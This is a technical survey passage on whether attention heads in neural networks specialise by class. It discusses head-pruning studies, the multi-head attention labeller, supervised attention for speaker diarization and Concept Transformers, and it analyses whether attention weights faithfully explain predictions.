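These experiments show what a new classifier can extract from a head, which may differ from what the original network uses. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, ran a more direct test of what a network uses. They ranked the heads of the language model Mistral-7B by how well the model's own vectors for country names could reconstruct each head's output, then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads, 0.8 per cent of the total, noticeably reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer was a country and affected other questions less. Reversing random heads had no significant effect.

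In an image-and-text model, the heads selected for two sets of digit images overlapped substantially. Reversing these heads also made the model worse at recognizing traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Related tasks evidently use some of the same heads because they rely on some of the same evidence.

Heads at several depths of a network can also follow the same concept. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, looked for heads that attend according to a concept, such as "animal" or "joy", and also strengthen its signal in their output. Every concept had at least one such head in every model, with a median of six and a maximum of nine. The method considered only the best head at each of six to nine depths, so two suitable heads in the same layer would count as one. Goldberg and colleagues then removed heads from a single layer, starting with those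 most aligned with the concept. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, this shrank the gap between the strongest concept signals and typical ones more than removing heads in random order did.

### Choosing heads for each class after training

If classes rely on different heads, a classifier should improve when each class can choose its own. Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, tried this with audio-language models whose weights they left unchanged. For each head, they averaged the outputs for a few labelled recordings of each class. They then compared a new recording with these averages, which gives a probability for every class from every head. The reliability of a head for class c is the average, over the labelled recordings of that class, of

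max(0, p(c) − the highest probability of any other class)

If a head gives a recording of a dog's bark a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for the next most likely class, the recording adds the difference, 0.3, to the average. If the head gives another class a higher probability than "dog", the recording adds nothing. The method then keeps the most reliable heads for each class and gives more weight to the better ones.

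On VGGSound, which has 309 classes of sound, Qwen2-Audio reached 85.64 per cent accuracy when selected heads had equal votes, 87.02 when each head had one weight for all classes, and 88.15 when each head had a separate weight for each class. So slightly less than half of the gain over equal votes came from letting the weights differ by class. On a two-class task, telling genuine from synthetic speech, separate weights did worse than shared ones (61.10 against 69.07 on macro-F1), which Mehta and colleagues attribute to overfitting on few examples.

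They also varied the number of heads per class with a second model, Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Heads per class | Chosen by reliability | Chosen and weighted at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.10 | 27.35 |
| 40 | 87.85 | 68.52 |
| 100 | 86.95 | 79.79 |

In CALM, five well-chosen heads provided most of the accuracy, but accuracy was highest with 40, and even 100 random heads contained much of the information. Some heads were useful for particular classes, while a smaller set was useful for many. These results concern the heads' outputs and do not show which part of a recording a head attended to.

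### Heads with several unrelated jobs

A head that looks specialised on one dataset may do other things elsewhere. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, re-examined a head in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad range of text it had three distinct behaviours:

- From a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which is the behaviour already known.
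- From the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", which the model reads as two pieces.
- From the last three digits of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1" in 1776. It does this strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which made Luger and colleagues fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated. They have not run a more direct test, which would be to split the head into three and check that the parts together reproduce the original.

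The opposite mistake is also possible. Another head seemed to specialise in answering multiple-choice questions, but on broader text it appeared to have one general function, finding relevant earlier content for the model to repeat. The analysis of the Label Attention Layer counted only syntactic categories in one collection of text, so it could not have detected either case.

Heads with several jobs seem to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) classified 14 of the 144 heads in the language model GPT-2 small as plausibly having one job, another eight as having one job with minor exceptions, and 82 per cent as having several. The distinction between one job and several is unclear, since a head that responds to several unrelated contexts could also count as one general "context" head.

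One job can also be spread over several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, broke the weights of a small language model into simpler components and found that none of the query or key components they examined sat entirely in one head. Removing a single query component sharply reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them strongly. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), about a quarter of the learned attention units were spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case in a real large language model, but they count only behaviours that are hard to interpret from any one head, which is a stricter test.

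Even a head with a recognisable function can attend strongly to a word that does not help explain what the head is doing. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". This head responds to places that do not belong together, and an earlier head had stored information about Zambia at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

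### Obstacles to one head per class

Theoretical work suggests that heads learn different patterns only under certain conditions. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) analyses a simplified model with two heads and finds that both learn the same pattern unless the amount of training data exceeds a critical threshold. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) built a related model to capture how heads specialise in stages while many remain redundant. Its heads start out unspecialised and then align one after another with different signals in the data. If real classifiers behave similarly, a rare class might never get a head of its own.

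Which head ends up with which classes also depends partly on random differences in the heads' starting values. Rosner and colleagues point out that heads with identical starting values would stay identical if training involved no randomness. Head 35 in one trained parser therefore need not correspond to head 35 in another.

Giving a network one head per class is not enough to match each head to a single class. The designer has to force the match, either by connecting each head to a single output or by adding a loss. This goes against how networks divide the work without such a constraint, since related classes share heads and single classes use several. Separate heads for "3" and "8", for example, would each have to learn digit features that one shared head could supply.

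Still, imposing a division may not reduce accuracy. Koresh and colleagues propose assigning each head a subset of classes in advance, possibly with some overlap. In preliminary experiments, strengthening the training signal for each head's chosen classes produced the intended split, and they say it might even increase accuracy. A strict one-to-one assignment seems most feasible in a final layer, where each class's head can use features computed by earlier, unassigned heads. But the final heads' attention weights would then describe only the last step of the computation, leaving the shared work in earlier layers unexplained.

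## Using each head's scores as word labels: the multi-head attention labeller

One way to make each head correspond to a class is to also use its attention scores to label which words belong to that class. If the head for negative words gives "rehash" a high score, the word gets more weight in that head and the model labels it negative. Training the model to correct a wrong label therefore also changes its attention. Pîslar and Rei built such a model in 2020, with one head for each word label. It extends two earlier models by Marek Rei and Anders Søgaard, each of which had a single attention map and was limited to a single yes-or-no question.

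### One question and one attention map

Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, wanted to find the words that express uncertainty, for example, using only sentences that people had labelled as uncertain or not. Their network reads a sentence word by word in both directions and produces a vector hᵢ for each word that also reflects the words around it. A small further network turns hᵢ into an attention score eᵢ. Then

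ãᵢ = σ(eᵢ)

aᵢ = ãᵢ / Σₖ ãₖ

The sigmoid value ãᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the word's label. A word with a value above 0.5 counts as uncertain. Dividing ãᵢ by the sum of these values across the sentence gives the attention weight aᵢ. The network uses the weighted sum of the vectors hᵢ as its summary of the sentence, and two final layers turn this summary into the probability that the sentence is uncertain.

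Softmax weights have no such cut-off, and they tend to favour a single word, though a sentence can contain several uncertain words or none. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 3 and −2. Their sigmoid values are 0.88, 0.95 and 0.12, so the first two count as uncertain. Normalising these values gives attention weights of 0.45, 0.49 and 0.06, whereas a softmax would give 0.27, 0.73 and 0.005. The sigmoid treats the two uncertain words almost equally, but it also leaves more weight on the third. In a long sentence, the weight on such low-scoring words can add up to more than half the total. With two words at 3 and twenty at −2, the twenty together get 56 per cent of the weight, against 6 per cent under softmax.

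Because the training data contain no word labels, Rei and Søgaard rely on two assumptions. A sentence has uncertain words only if it is itself uncertain, and no sentence consists entirely of uncertain words. The loss for one sentence is

(ŷ − y)² + 0.01 × [(min ãᵢ)² + (max ãᵢ − y)²]

where y is 1 for an uncertain sentence and 0 for any other, and ŷ is the predicted probability. The minimum term pushes the lowest sigmoid value in the sentence towards zero. The maximum term pushes the highest one towards the sentence's own label. Learning about the members of a group from a label on the whole group is called multiple-instance learning. Most such work on text treats sentences or paragraphs as the members, according to *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (2025), so going down to single words is unusual.

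Rei and Søgaard tested the method on datasets that mark expressions of uncertainty in scientific papers (CoNLL 2010), errors in essays by learners of English (FCE), and positive and negative phrases in tweets. They compared it with two other ways to get word labels from sentence labels. One uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to a word affects the sentence prediction. The other counts how often a word and its neighbours occur in sentences of the class. The table gives F1 for the word labels.

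| Words to find | Attention | Gradients | Word counts | Tagger trained on word labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 73.26 | 16.18 | 26.59 | 79.08 |
| Learners' errors | 28.27 | 21.65 | 24.63 | 34.76 |
| Negative phrases | 19.23 | 16.90 | 16.48 | 37.02 |
| Positive phrases | 30.45 | 27.92 | 21.51 | 42.24 |

On the uncertainty task, attention reached 93 per cent of the score of a tagger trained on every word label. Its large lead over the other methods on this task is partly due to the choice of cut-off, because gradients have no natural threshold. Mean average precision, which depends only on how the words are ranked, was 87.86 for attention, 80.38 for gradients and 81.78 for word counts.

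The attention and gradient columns describe the same trained network. Attention agrees better with the human labels, but that doesn't mean it better explains how the network decides. In one error, the positive-sentiment detector gave a high weight to "disappointing". Rei and Søgaard explain that a negative word is evidence that the text is not positive. If they are right, the attention faithfully showed what the network used, even though the word label was wrong. A single set of attention weights for a yes-or-no question has to include the evidence for both answers, which is a reason to want separate heads for positive and negative words.

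### Adding labelled words

Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens*, kept this design and added word labels to the training data. The new loss is the sum of (ãᵢ − tᵢ)² over the words, where tᵢ is the word's entry in the label mask. They also kept the minimum and maximum terms and trained the network to predict neighbouring words, which needs no labels. The table shows the F1 score for whole sentences after adding each loss separately to the basic model. The two sentiment tasks use film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

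| Added loss | Uncertainty | Learners' errors | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.87 | 85.21 | 89.77 | 93.96 |
| Word labels | 85.90 | 85.41 | 91.97 | 95.82 |
| Predicting neighbouring words | 85.70 | 85.48 | 89.71 | 94.02 |
| Minimum and maximum | 83.95 | 85.21 | 89.81 | 93.79 |
| All losses | 87.17 | 86.01 | 91.71 | 96.09 |

Word labels clearly improved sentiment classification, while predicting neighbouring words barely helped. For detecting uncertainty, predicting neighbouring words helped nearly as much as the labels, and for detecting learners' errors it helped slightly more. On those two tasks, most of the accuracy gain from attention supervision was possible without word labels.

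Training on sentences also improved word labelling. Trained with all losses and only 20 per cent of the word labels, the model labelled words about as well as an ordinary tagger trained on all of them. With every word label, it reached an F0.5 score of 52.07 on learners' errors, against 45.07 for the same architecture trained only to label words. F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. Predicting neighbouring words probably accounts for some of the difference, since an earlier tagger of Rei's that also did this had reached 48.48.

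### From one map to a head for every label

Pîslar and Rei call their model the multi-head attention labeller, or MHAL. For film reviews, it has a head for positive words, a head for negative words and a head for the default label, which covers everything else. The network first combines a ready-made vector for each word with one built from the word's letters, which helps with misspelled and rare words. It then reads the sentence in both directions, as the binary models do. Each head h has its own query, from which the network computes an attention score eᵢₕ for every word i. The model uses this score twice:

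word label: tᵢₕ = exp(eᵢₕ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ), with the sum over all heads k

attention weight: aᵢₕ = σ(eᵢₕ) / Σⱼ σ(eⱼₕ), with the sum over all words j

(The published formula for the word label prints the number of words as the upper limit of its sum, but the text around it makes clear that the sum runs over heads.)

Each head uses its weights to combine the words into its own summary of the sentence, and the network computes the probabilities of the sentence labels from these summaries. Suppose the scores for "a total rehash" are as follows.

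| Word | Default head | Negative head | Positive head |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| total | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| rehash | −1 | 3 | −2 |

A softmax over each word's row gives the probabilities of its labels. "Total" gets the negative label with a probability of 0.87, "rehash" gets the negative label with 0.98, and "a" gets the default label with 0.99. The attention weights come from the columns. The negative head has the same three scores as in the earlier example, so its weights are 0.45 for "total", 0.49 for "rehash" and 0.06 for "a".

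The positive column shows how the weights alone can mislead. None of the three words is positive, and their sigmoid values are all below 0.13. But the weights must sum to one, so the positive head still puts 0.42 on "total", 0.42 on "rehash" and 0.17 on "a". Someone who saw only these weights might conclude that the model scored "total rehash" as positive.

### A gap between the label and the attention

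In the binary models, the sigmoid value is the word's label, so if the labels are right, every word outside the class has a value below 0.5. Word labels and attention weights are less closely connected in MHAL, because the labels depend on comparing a word's scores across heads and the weights depend on comparing scores across words.

Suppose another word in the review, "film", scores 2 in the negative head, 4 in the default head and very low in the positive head. The model correctly gives it the default label, with a probability of 0.88. But the sigmoid of 2 is also 0.88, so the negative head gives "film" the same weight as "total", which the model labels negative. The negative head can therefore attend to neutral words even when every word label in the sentence is right.

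This happens because adding a constant to all of a softmax's inputs does not change its output. Subtracting 4 from each of the scores for "film" leaves −2 in the negative head and 0 in the default head. The word label is unchanged, but the sigmoid value in the negative head falls from 0.88 to 0.12. A loss on the word labels is therefore the same in both cases. The loss on the sentence label can differ, but it favours attention that matches the word labels only if such attention helps to predict the sentence label. Computing each head's weights from the label probabilities tᵢₕ, divided by their sum over the words, would tie the attention to the word labels.

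How often this happens in a trained MHAL is unknown. Pîslar and Rei published pictures of the scores for several sentences, but they normalised those scores across heads, so the pictures show the word labels. A head that attended to the wrong words would still look correct in them.

### The losses

With all its parts switched on, MHAL minimises

L = L_sent + L_tok + 0.01 L_attn + 0.1 L_LM + 0.5 R_q

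L_sent is the negative log probability the model gives to the correct sentence label, and L_tok is the same quantity for the word labels, summed over the words. L_tok supervises the attention, but it affects the attention weights only through the scores.

L_attn adapts the earlier maximum term to several labels. It rewards the model for finding at least one word with the sentence's label and at least one with the default label. L_LM is again the loss for predicting neighbouring words. R_q is a penalty that grows as the heads' queries become more alike, one of several that researchers use to stop heads from becoming too similar.

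The last term made little difference. When Pîslar and Rei added it to a model trained on word and sentence labels, F1 for sentences in SST went from 77.30 to 77.34, and F1 for words in SST and in a collection of news stories did not change. Among the word scores, only F0.5 on the learners' essays improved, from 24.47 to 25.34. Pîslar and Rei infer that the heads learn distinct representations. That may be true, but the word labels already force the heads to differ, so the penalty would have little effect.

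### Accuracy with all, some and none of the word labels

Pîslar and Rei used three datasets. SST has 8,544 training sentences, and both sentences and words are labelled positive, negative or neutral, so each head corresponds to a sentence class. CoNLL-2003 has 14,041 training sentences from news stories, and its word labels mark people, places, organisations and other names. In "New talks in Chechnya as Lebed waits for Yeltsin", "Chechnya" is labelled as a place and "Lebed" and "Yeltsin" as people. The sentence label records only whether the sentence contains a name. Similarly, the FCE essays have word labels for five kinds of error and a sentence label for whether there is any error. On these two datasets, each head therefore corresponds to a word label rather than to a class that the sentence classifier predicts.

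The table compares MHAL with an ordinary word tagger and an ordinary sentence classifier that has one attention map. Each score is an average over five training runs.

| Task | Ordinary network, one kind of label | MHAL, both kinds | MHAL, both kinds and extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST sentences (F1) | 73.18 | 77.30 | 77.53 |
| SST words (F1) | 78.16 | 79.21 | 79.65 |
| CoNLL-2003 sentences (F1) | 98.22 | 98.50 | 98.47 |
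| CoNLL-2003 words (F1) | 90.45 | 91.37 | 91.38 |
| FCE sentences (F1) | 84.67 | 85.13 | 85.17 |
| FCE words (F0.5) | 23.48 | 24.47 | 28.25 |

MHAL did better on every task, but the gain was large only on SST sentences. SST is the dataset where heads and sentence classes coincide. The extra losses made a difference mainly in finding learners' errors, as they did in the binary model.

MHAL also needed fewer word labels than the ordinary tagger. With the extra losses and the labels of all sentences, it approached the score the tagger reached with all the word labels while using only 30 to 50 per cent of them. Some of that saving may come from predicting neighbouring words, which the tagger did not do. Pîslar and Rei derived the sentence labels for CoNLL-2003 and FCE from the word labels, so anyone who wanted to save on word labels there would have to collect sentence labels separately, though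 these are cheaper.

Without any word labels, the results were poor.

| Words | Random labels | MHAL, no word labels | MHAL, all word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (F1) | 16.59 | 30.22 | 79.65 |
| CoNLL-2003 (F1) | 15.87 | 25.92 | 91.38 |
| FCE (F0.5) | 4.50 | 6.28 | 28.25 |

Even the scores in the middle column are on the high side, because these runs used labelled words in the development data to decide when to stop training. Without the extra losses, MHAL beat random labels only on CoNLL-2003.

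Unlike the binary model, which scored 73.26 on uncertainty, MHAL had to distinguish several kinds of word. A label recording that a sentence contains a name doesn't show whether the name belongs to a person or a place. The four heads for names could swap roles without making any sentence prediction worse, so training on sentence labels cannot determine which head takes which role. In SST, the sentence labels do separate positive from negative, but MHAL still fell far short of the supervised score. Assigning a head to a label is therefore not enough to make it find that label's words, which the heads learned to do mostly from the word labels.

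### Separating the labels from the heads

Unlike the ordinary networks, MHAL has a head for each word label and trains on both word and sentence labels. Pîslar and Rei argue that the benefit comes from solving the task at both levels, since all the models trained on the same sentences. Extra text therefore can't explain the benefit, but extra labels could. In SST, MHAL trained on more than 160,000 word labels that the sentence classifier did not use.

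Pîslar and Rei have a better case for the word labels in CoNLL-2003 and FCE. Adding sentence labels improved the tagging there, even though they contain no information beyond the word labels. But the second task might have helped just as much without going through the attention heads. Pîslar and Rei did not test this with a baseline network trained on both kinds of label with a separate output for each.

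Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Jointly Trained Sequential Labeling and Classification by Sparse Attention Neural Networks*, had trained something close to it on requests to an airline travel system. For each request, the network predicts an intent, such as finding a flight, and labels words such as the departure city. It makes both predictions from the same word vectors, and no attention weight depends on a word label. Training on both tasks raised the F1 score for words from 93.74 to 95.54 and cut the error rate for intents from 7.21 to 6.32 per cent. Joint training can therefore improve both levels without tied heads, and it may account for part of MHAL's gain.

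Ma and colleagues also trained a version without the word labels. With an ordinary attention layer, its intent error rate was 5.61 per cent, against 5.71 per cent with the labels. With a penalty that makes attention sparser, the rates were 5.42 per cent without the labels and 5.12 per cent with them. Once the network had attention, the word labels made little difference to the intent error rate.

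The opposite comparison keeps MHAL's heads and drops the word labels. Pîslar and Rei report it only briefly, in an appendix about when to stop training, but for SST it is their most informative evidence. They normally stopped training models without word labels when sentence classification no longer improved on the development data, and models with word labels when word labelling no longer improved. In the appendix, they try both rules.

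| Model | Word labels in training | Stopped according to | Accuracy on SST sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence classifier | No | Sentences | 65.47 |
| MHAL | No | Sentences | 71.08 |
| MHAL | No | Words | 68.64 |
| MHAL with extra losses | Yes | Words | 70.24 |

With the same stopping rule, the word labels added 1.6 points, so most of the 4.8-point gain over the ordinary classifier came without them. When MHAL stopped according to its sentence predictions, it was more accurate without word labels than the fully supervised version. The gain without word labels may come from the heads, but those runs apparently also used the extra losses, so the cause is uncertain.

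This pattern does not hold on the other datasets. Without word labels, MHAL scored 96.90 on CoNLL-2003 sentences and 78.03 on FCE sentences, slightly below the ordinary classifier's 97.13 and 78.56. These F1 scores include the default label, and the MHAL runs stopped according to an average of the two rules. Perhaps a separate head for each word label helps a sentence classifier only when the heads match the classes it predicts.

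In *Event Specific Attention for Polyphonic Sound Event Detection*, networks with a separate attention layer for each kind of sound did consistently better than networks with shared attention layers. This offers some support for dividing attention by class, but the comparison doesn't test using the scores as labels. Nobody in this line of work seems to have run all four models, with and without tied heads and with and without word labels.

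### Transformers and longer texts

All the models so far read a sentence word by word. In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (2021), Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei tried the binary method on RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer similar to BERT. The method did not label words well, even though RoBERTa is a much stronger language model. A transformer's own attention layers spread information about the sentence over many positions before the final attention map weighs them, so the classifier can do well with a map that covers almost all of them.

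Their remedy is to raise each sigmoid value to a power β before normalising:

aᵢ = ãᵢ^β / Σₖ ãₖ^β

In the earlier sentence with two uncertain words and twenty others, setting β to 2 cuts the twenty words' share of the total weight from 56 to 14 per cent. They found that sharpening the weights this way significantly improved the word labels.

The method failed again on longer texts. In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) applied it to Longformer, a transformer designed for long documents, and found that most words got sigmoid values close to 1. They attribute this to the minimum and maximum terms, which act on only two words in a document at a time. On average, only 5 per cent of the words received any training signal from these terms.

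They therefore added a ranked loss. In each document, it pushes the highest k per cent of the words' sigmoid values towards the document's label and the rest towards zero. This gives every word a training signal. However, k can be set from the share of words that annotators marked, so the method may still need some knowledge of the word labels. In a second model, RoBERTa processes each sentence separately, and one attention map then covers the whole document. The table gives their results for negative film reviews.

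| Model | Word F1 | Document F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 6.02 | – |
| Longformer's own attention | 5.71 | 94.60 |
| Longformer, sharpened weights | 8.34 | 93.52 |
| Longformer, ranked loss | 19.62 | 93.92 |
| RoBERTa by sentence, ranked loss | 27.27 | 90.82 |

The model that agreed best with the annotators was also the least accurate classifier. The loss of accuracy was greater on learners' essays, where processing sentences separately lowered document F1 from 89.10 to 81.32 on one collection, and the word labels were no better overall than with Longformer and the ranked loss. Reading one sentence at a time seems to keep information closer to the words it came from, but it also gives the classifier less context.

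Both transformer studies returned to yes-or-no classification with a single attention map. Bujel and colleagues, for instance, treated positive and negative reviews as two separate tasks. They did not test whether a transformer with a head for every label would keep MHAL's advantages.

### Agreement with labels is not a test of faithfulness

Bujel and colleagues state that they measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Rei and Søgaard are less careful, writing that their word labels "directly reflect the internal decisions of the composition model" and are therefore well suited to interpreting it. This is true of the binary model in a narrow sense, because the same number is used for a word's label and its weight. The sentence prediction uses only the weighted sum, so a position with no weight contributes nothing directly.

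But hᵢ also contains information from neighbouring words, so the classifier may use the "not" in "not good" even if the weight on "not" is zero. The weight also doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the probability of the class, as the example of "disappointing" showed. In MHAL, the labels can also differ from the weights, and the sentence classifier can use several summaries. MHAL could label every negative word correctly and still recognise a negative review mainly from the default head's summary.

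Pîslar and Rei did not measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency, and they did not alter the attention weights of a trained model. They present interpretability as a possible future use of MHAL, because training can make the model focus on the same evidence as people. A simple check would be to remove the negative head's summary from a trained MHAL and see whether the negative class loses more probability than the others.

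## Training attention matrices on label masks: speakers and visual concepts

In MHAL, the word labels act on the attention scores, so the weights can be wrong even when every label is right. Ye-Rin Jeoung and colleagues instead applied the loss directly to the weights in *Improving Transformer-based End-to-End Speaker Diarization* (2023). Speaker diarization means working out who speaks when in a recording. It is a form of sequence labelling that labels frames of audio, here a tenth of a second each, and a frame has two labels when two people talk at once.

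The starting point was the transformer in *End-to-End Neural Diarization* (2020), which gives each speaker a separate probability of talking in each frame. Every frame has its own query, so for a recording of T frames, each head produces a T by T matrix whose row i contains frame i's attention weights over all the frames.

Ordinary training had already made some heads track individual speakers. In one layer of the 2020 model, two of the four heads showed vertical stripes because frames throughout the recording attended to the moments when one particular person was talking. The other two heads were nearly diagonal, with each frame attending mostly to itself. *End-to-End Neural Diarization* interprets the diagonal heads as detectors of speech and silence, but Jeoung's team assumed they were redundant and retrained heads of this kind. The older results give some reason to doubt that assumption.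 A model with only two heads, enough for one per speaker, made more errors on real telephone calls than a model with four (16.49 against 13.66 per cent), though this doesn't show that the diagonal heads were responsible for the difference.

### A square mask for each speaker

Suppose a recording has four frames. Speaker A talks in frames 1 and 2, speaker B talks in frames 2 and 3, and frame 4 is silent. A's activity is the sequence (1, 1, 0, 0). The outer product of this sequence with itself is a 4×4 mask with a one wherever A talks in both the row's frame and the column's frame.

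| Row | A's mask | Best possible attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 0 |
| Frame 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 0 |
| Frame 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| Frame 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

B's mask has its four ones where rows 2 and 3 cross columns 2 and 3. One head trains towards each mask, with the loss

L_S = Σₛ (1/T²) Σᵢⱼ H(mᵢⱼ, aᵢⱼ)

where s runs over the speakers, m is the speaker's mask, a is the weight matrix of that speaker's head and H is binary cross-entropy. The model adds this loss to its ordinary diarization loss.

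The weights cannot equal the mask because each row of a softmax sums to one. Take a row for a frame in which the speaker is active, and let n be the number of that speaker's active frames. The row's loss is

−Σ ln aⱼ (over the active frames) − Σ ln(1 − aⱼ) (over the others)

Any weight on the other frames raises both sums, so the best row puts none there. The weights on the n active frames then add up to one, and the first sum is smallest when their product is largest, which happens when they are equal. The best row therefore puts 1/n on each active frame, and its loss is n ln n.

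In a row for an inactive frame, only the second sum remains, and it covers every frame. The curve −ln(1 − a) gets steeper as a grows, so moving weight from a heavier frame to a lighter one always lowers the loss, and the best row is uniform, with 1/T everywhere. In the example, the four rows have losses of at least 1.39, 1.39, 1.15 and 1.15, so A's loss, which is their sum divided by 16, can't fall below 0.32.

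The mismatch does little harm for active frames, because dividing each row of the mask by its number of ones would give a target the head could reach without changing the best weights. For inactive frames, it changes the meaning of the target. A row of zeros means attending to nothing, but the closest a softmax can get is attending to every frame equally, so the head still passes on an average of the whole recording. Separate sigmoids, as in SCOUTER, could match both kinds of row.

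The loss also barely enforces the uniform rows. Suppose a speaker is active in 200 of 500 frames. For an inactive frame, spreading the weight over all 500 frames gives a loss of 1.001, and spreading it over the speaker's 200 frames gives 1.003. For an active frame, the same two patterns give 1,243.5 and 1,059.7. A head with the vertical stripes that ordinary training produced would therefore come very close to the minimum, although the mask contains blocks.

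### Slots and overlapping speech

The order of the speakers in a recording is arbitrary, so labels can't determine which of two people should be the model's first output. Training computes the diarization loss for every possible order, keeps the order with the lowest loss, and arranges the masks to match. A head therefore tracks an output slot. The first slot may be the caller in one recording and the person who answers in the next, so its head can't be given a name that holds across recordings, as a head for negative words can.

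Jeoung's team rank the heads by the sum of the diagonal weights in each head's attention matrix. This sum is large when frames mostly attend to themselves. They train the two highest-ranked heads on the speaker masks, but do not say whether they repeat the ranking as training changes the heads.

A second loss, for overlapping speech, assigns 0 to silent frames, √0.5 to frames with one speaker and 1 to frames with two. In the example, the frames get the values (0.71, 1, 0.71, 0). As before, the target matrix is the outer product of this sequence with itself. The loss is the squared error between this target and the attention matrix of one head.

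The sum-to-one constraint distorts the target more here. In a long recording, the best attention row puts its weight where the target is highest. Once there are five overlapped frames (half a second of audio), the best row for any speech frame puts all its weight on the overlapped frames. Frames with one speaker get none, even though their targets are 0.5 or 0.71.

### Error rates on telephone calls

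The diarization error rate is the total duration of missed speech, false alarms and speech assigned to the wrong person, divided by total speaking time. Jeoung's team measured it on 148 two-person calls from the CALLHOME collection, using a model with four transformer blocks.

| Attention loss | Block | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.46 |
| Speaker | First | 10.33 |
| Speaker | Second | 10.48 |
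| Speaker | Third | 10.05 |
| Speaker | Fourth | 8.75 |
| Speaker, heads chosen without the ranking | Fourth | 9.30 |
| Overlap | Fourth | 8.93 |
| Speaker and overlap | Both in the fourth | 8.81 |
| Speaker and overlap | Fourth and first | 8.67 |

The speaker loss made a large difference only in the last block. Choosing diagonal heads seems to have helped, but the loss still produced about two thirds of its gain when the researchers skipped the ranking and used the first two heads.

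The overlap loss lowered the error almost as much as the speaker masks did, even though its target contains no information about which person is talking. A method that adds the ordinary diarization loss at every block, with no target for attention, had an error of 9.04 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore did not require a head for each speaker. The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret because the researchers do not report how much results vary between training runs.

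Later that year, the same group made the targets without labels in *Self-Distillation into Self-Attention Heads* (Jeoung, Choi and colleagues, 2023). They trained heads in the first block towards either the model's own speaker outputs, multiplied by themselves, or the weights of heads in higher blocks. The error fell to 8.58 and 8.53 per cent, slightly below the best result with label masks. Part of the benefit may come from timing, however, because they added these losses in a second stage of training. When they used the losses only in the first stage, as they had with the label masks, the errors were 9.26 and 9.11 per cent.

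The evidence on interpretability is visual. Jeoung's team show the weights of four heads for one call, and the patterns away from the diagonal are clearer in two of them after supervision. They do not measure how much weight falls on the right speaker's frames, which would test plausibility, or disable a head to see whether its speaker's predictions get worse. The layer also mixes the four heads' outputs and passes them through a feed-forward network, so the prediction for a speaker may not depend mainly on that speaker's head.

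### Attention to named concepts

*Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues, 2022) also trains attention on labels, but computes the class from the attention using only a linear formula. The labels are concepts, which are attributes people can name, such as a black wing or a red forehead. The Concept Transformer replaces the final layer of an image classifier. Each patch of the image supplies a query, and each concept has a learned vector that supplies a key and a value. For every patch, a softmax over the concepts gives weights αₚ꜀ that sum to one. Each concept therefore has its own column in the attention matrix A, but the heads are not assigned to concepts.

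The training loss is

L = L_cls + λ‖A − H‖²

where L_cls is the ordinary classification loss, λ sets the strength of the supervision and the last term is the sum of squared differences between the weights and a target matrix H. H records which patches contain which concepts. Rigotti and colleagues describe it as a distribution, so a patch with two concepts can have a target of ½ for each, which a softmax can match. But a patch of empty sky must also divide a full unit of weight among the concepts.

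On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, the model reached 88.0 per cent accuracy with concept labels and 76.9 per cent without them. Hong, Park and Pavlic, in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, reran both versions and got 86.4 and 75.4 per cent, so the gap of 11 points appears to be real. But it overstates how much the labels add to an ordinary classifier. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *ASCENT-ViT*, found that adding a similar supervised concept layer to a plain vision transformer raised accuracy only from 82.9 to 84.4 per cent. Much of the larger gap is probably due to the concept layer classifying poorly without concept labels.

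On aPascal, a dataset of everyday objects with attributes such as "wheel" and "furry", the labels changed the attention a great deal but had very little effect on accuracy.

| λ | Concept error | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 84.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 85.1 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 85.8 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 85.4 |

The concept error, which measures the difference between the weights and the labels, fell to a quarter of its original value. In a third task, deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, the concepts were the ten digits. Using them raised accuracy by about five points with 100 to 500 training images, but with 7,000 images the model reached 99 per cent with or without them. The supervision consistently made the attention more plausible, but the gain in accuracy depended on the task and the amount of data.

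### Faithful by design

Rigotti and colleagues claim that the explanations are also faithful by design. Averaging a concept's weights over all patches gives its relevance γ꜀. The logit of class i is then

logitᵢ = Σ꜀ β꜀ᵢ γ꜀

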